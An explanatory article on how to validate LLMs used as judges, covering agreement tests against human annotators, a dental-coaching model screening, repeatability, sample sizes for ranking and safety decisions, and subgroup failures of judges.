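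Six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, were tested on ten datasets. For nine of the datasets, at least one model passed. No model passed on MT-Bench, whose pairwise comparisons are the task closest to ranking models. Each MT-Bench item had only about two expert labels, so the model usually had to match a single remaining expert.

Passing the test doesn't show that a judge can rank models. When people rated the factual consistency of summaries, they gave the top score 89% of the time. The small model Mistral-7B passed this part of the test because it gave the top score about as often, but a judge that gives nearly everything the top score is little help in deciding which model writes better summaries.

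### How judges compare across tasks

*LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco et al., 2024) compared 11 models with human annotators on 20 datasets. GPT-4o did best overall. Its agreement with people averaged 0.28 on tasks with fixed categories, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and its correlation with human scores averaged 0.50 on graded tasks. Its results varied widely by task. It reached 0.84 when judging which of two answers followed instructions better, but 0.01 on medical safety.

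Bavaresco and colleagues found that, on graded tasks, all the models agreed more with non-experts than with experts. The models also agreed more with people when judging human writing than when judging model output, which is what a judge has to assess when it ranks models. The researchers recommended checking a judge against human labels for each new task, and warned that people and models may agree because they share a bias.

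The models in that study are now old, but newer results also depend heavily on the task. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) presents a version of the alternative annotator test that doesn't require the same people to label every item. The test draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the model's, and measures how much agreement changes. The model passes if the data show that disagreement rises by less than 10%.

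The study covered 18 models and 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 95 when each used its best prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt. With the standard prompt, every model passed on restaurant reviews and none passed on persuasion or loneliness. About 100 items were often enough for a model to pass.

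One image dataset had known answers, which made it possible to check the test itself. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average annotator, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is good evidence that the test works when people are usually right, as the annotators were here (94% of the time). The test can't detect errors that the model shares with people.

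The results are less useful for ranking models by human preference. On most of the datasets in which people chose between model outputs, human agreement was below 0.2, and Omar and colleagues advise against using the test on such data. In their simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass the test once human agreement fell below 0.1.

### A screening with no ground truth

*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* describes a choice its researchers faced in October 2026 between two small models for coaching dental hygiene students. They had trained both on examples that Claude Sonnet 5 wrote and no dental expert had checked. Five LLM judges scored the replies on seven criteria, such as correctness and safety. Three could run on the institution's own computers, and two were commercial models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol.

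The researchers first looked for missing scores and broken replies. They then compared the local judges with the commercial ones, checked whether judges favoured their own model family, and tested whether the choice of coach depended on the judge. Experts were to grade a selection of replies only after these checks, and they have not yet done so.

Two local judges went through to the next stage because, on six of the seven criteria, their agreement with the commercial judges was not distinguishable from the commercial judges' agreement with each other. This was a low bar, since the commercial judges' safety scores had a correlation of only 0.34. A local judge could also pass with a lower correlation than the commercial pair's. On relevance, one passed with a correlation 0.16 lower because the uncertainty range, from 0.36 lower to 0.01 higher, included zero.

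The screening did not separate the two coaches on any criterion. The Granite-4.1-8B coach scored better in 29 of 35 combinations of judge and criterion, but the judges graded the same replies, so these are far from 35 independent results. One judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, flagged invented facts in 39% of the other coach's replies and 21.5% of the Granite coach's. In 39 cases no other judge agreed, and only an expert could tell whether these were real errors or false alarms.

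The screening was still useful for finding faults. It showed that the other coach, based on Qwen3-8B, sometimes kept writing repeated or unrelated text until it reached the length limit. The researchers chose Granite for expert review partly because it never did this.

### What repeatability can establish

Asking a judge to score the same answers twice measures how noisy its scores are. If the two sets of scores correlate at 0.49 and the noise is independent, neither set can correlate above √0.49 = 0.7 with true quality. Low repeatability is therefore a good reason to reject a judge, or to average several of its scores.

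High repeatability rules out noise but not systematic error. The two small judges in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* nearly always repeated their scores but agreed poorly with people. Human disagreement can't explain this, because the nine raters' scores had an average pairwise correlation of 0.97. In the dental study, local judges that had failed to return a score for some items failed in the same way when the researchers reran those items.

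### Practical tests

**Fresh human labels.** The most direct test is to have people label a random sample of the new questions. A hundred labeled questions may be enough to tell whether a judge can replace an annotator, but they are often too few to rank two models. Suppose one model is right on 93% of questions and another on 90%, and on 8% of questions only one of the two is right. With 100 questions, the three-point gap has a standard error of 2.8 points. It takes about 350 questions to make the gap twice its standard error.

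Experts can skip questions where both models give the same short answer, because the label can't affect which model is better. In this example, they might need to label only about 35 questions to compare the two. This method doesn't work for essays, and it doesn't measure either model's accuracy. A tester can also use a larger random sample to correct bias in a judge's scores. Dietz's argument is a reason to renew the labels in every cycle.

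A tester can check a ranking on pairs whose order is known, by damaging some of a model's answers and confirming that the damaged copy ranks below the original. The dental study included a natural version of this test because 35 replies ran on until the length limit. Four of the five judges scored these replies 0.37 to 0.55 lower for relevance than other replies, on a scale from 0 to 1. The fifth, Granite-4.2-30B, scored them only 0.01 lower. The replies were not a random sample, but the gap between the judges is large enough to cast doubt on Granite-4.2-30B.

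Damaging 2%, 5% and 10% of a copy's answers shows how small a difference the method can detect. But random damage also makes the copy disagree with the rest of the pool, so a method that only counts agreement will pass. An improved copy is a harder test. The tester takes labelled questions that most of the pool gets wrong, corrects one model's answers to them, and checks whether the corrected copy moves up the ranking. A method that only counts agreement will fail, because the corrected copy no longer matches the models that share the mistake.

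The tester removes one developer's family of models at a time, both as contestants and as judges, and repeats the ranking. If two of the remaining models swap places, their order depends on which other models are in the pool. In a smaller version of this test, the dental researchers removed the judge from Granite's own family. The Granite coach still led in 24 of 28 combinations, so its lead did not depend on that judge. A stable ranking can still be wrong if all the families share an error.

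One way to test a label-free ranking is to fix its prompts, judges and weights, wait for new models, and then compare its ranking of them with human labels. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) used this design for a tool that predicts a model's benchmark scores from those of other models. For each of 27 target models, the tool learned only from models released earlier and from one, five or ten of the target's own scores. A few of the target's scores helped more than data on additional older models. The tool relies on labelled benchmarks, but the result suggests spending a limited labelling budget on the newest models.

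Treating correlated judges as independent makes the margin of error too small. Nine judges who each grade 1,000 answers produce 9,000 verdicts. If 70% of the verdicts are approvals and the tester treats them all as independent, the standard error is 0.5 percentage points. If the panel is worth only 2.18 independent votes, as Kohli's was, the standard error is about 1 point. A tester can account for the correlation by resampling whole questions and keeping all the verdicts on each question together. The wider margin still doesn't include any bias the judges share.

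### How much proof each decision needs

A team choosing a model for its own task can use a label-free method to narrow the field to two or three candidates, then have people check the questions on which the candidates' answers differ. If this check shows no clear difference between the models, the team can choose by price or speed.

A public leaderboard needs stronger evidence because it ranks every pair of models and developers have a reason to train for it. Twenty models form 190 pairs, so if all the models were equally good, testing each pair at the usual 5% level would produce about nine or ten false differences. The publisher should correct for multiple comparisons, show models as tied when the tests can't separate them, and keep checking the top places against new human labels.

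A safety decision depends on how often a model fails, not on its rank. If people check a random sample of answers and find no failures, they can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3 divided by the number of answers checked. To show that a model fails less than once in 1,000 answers, they would need to check about 3,000 without finding a failure. A judge can help find failures, but people also have to check answers it didn't flag, because it may have missed some.

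Good average agreement with people can also hide a failure that affects one group. Omar and colleagues tested judges on a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations. Four judges passed when compared with all the annotators together, but only one of these also passed in each of 13 demographic groups. The other three failed when compared with Latinx annotators, so their safety verdicts could miss harms that this group recognises.
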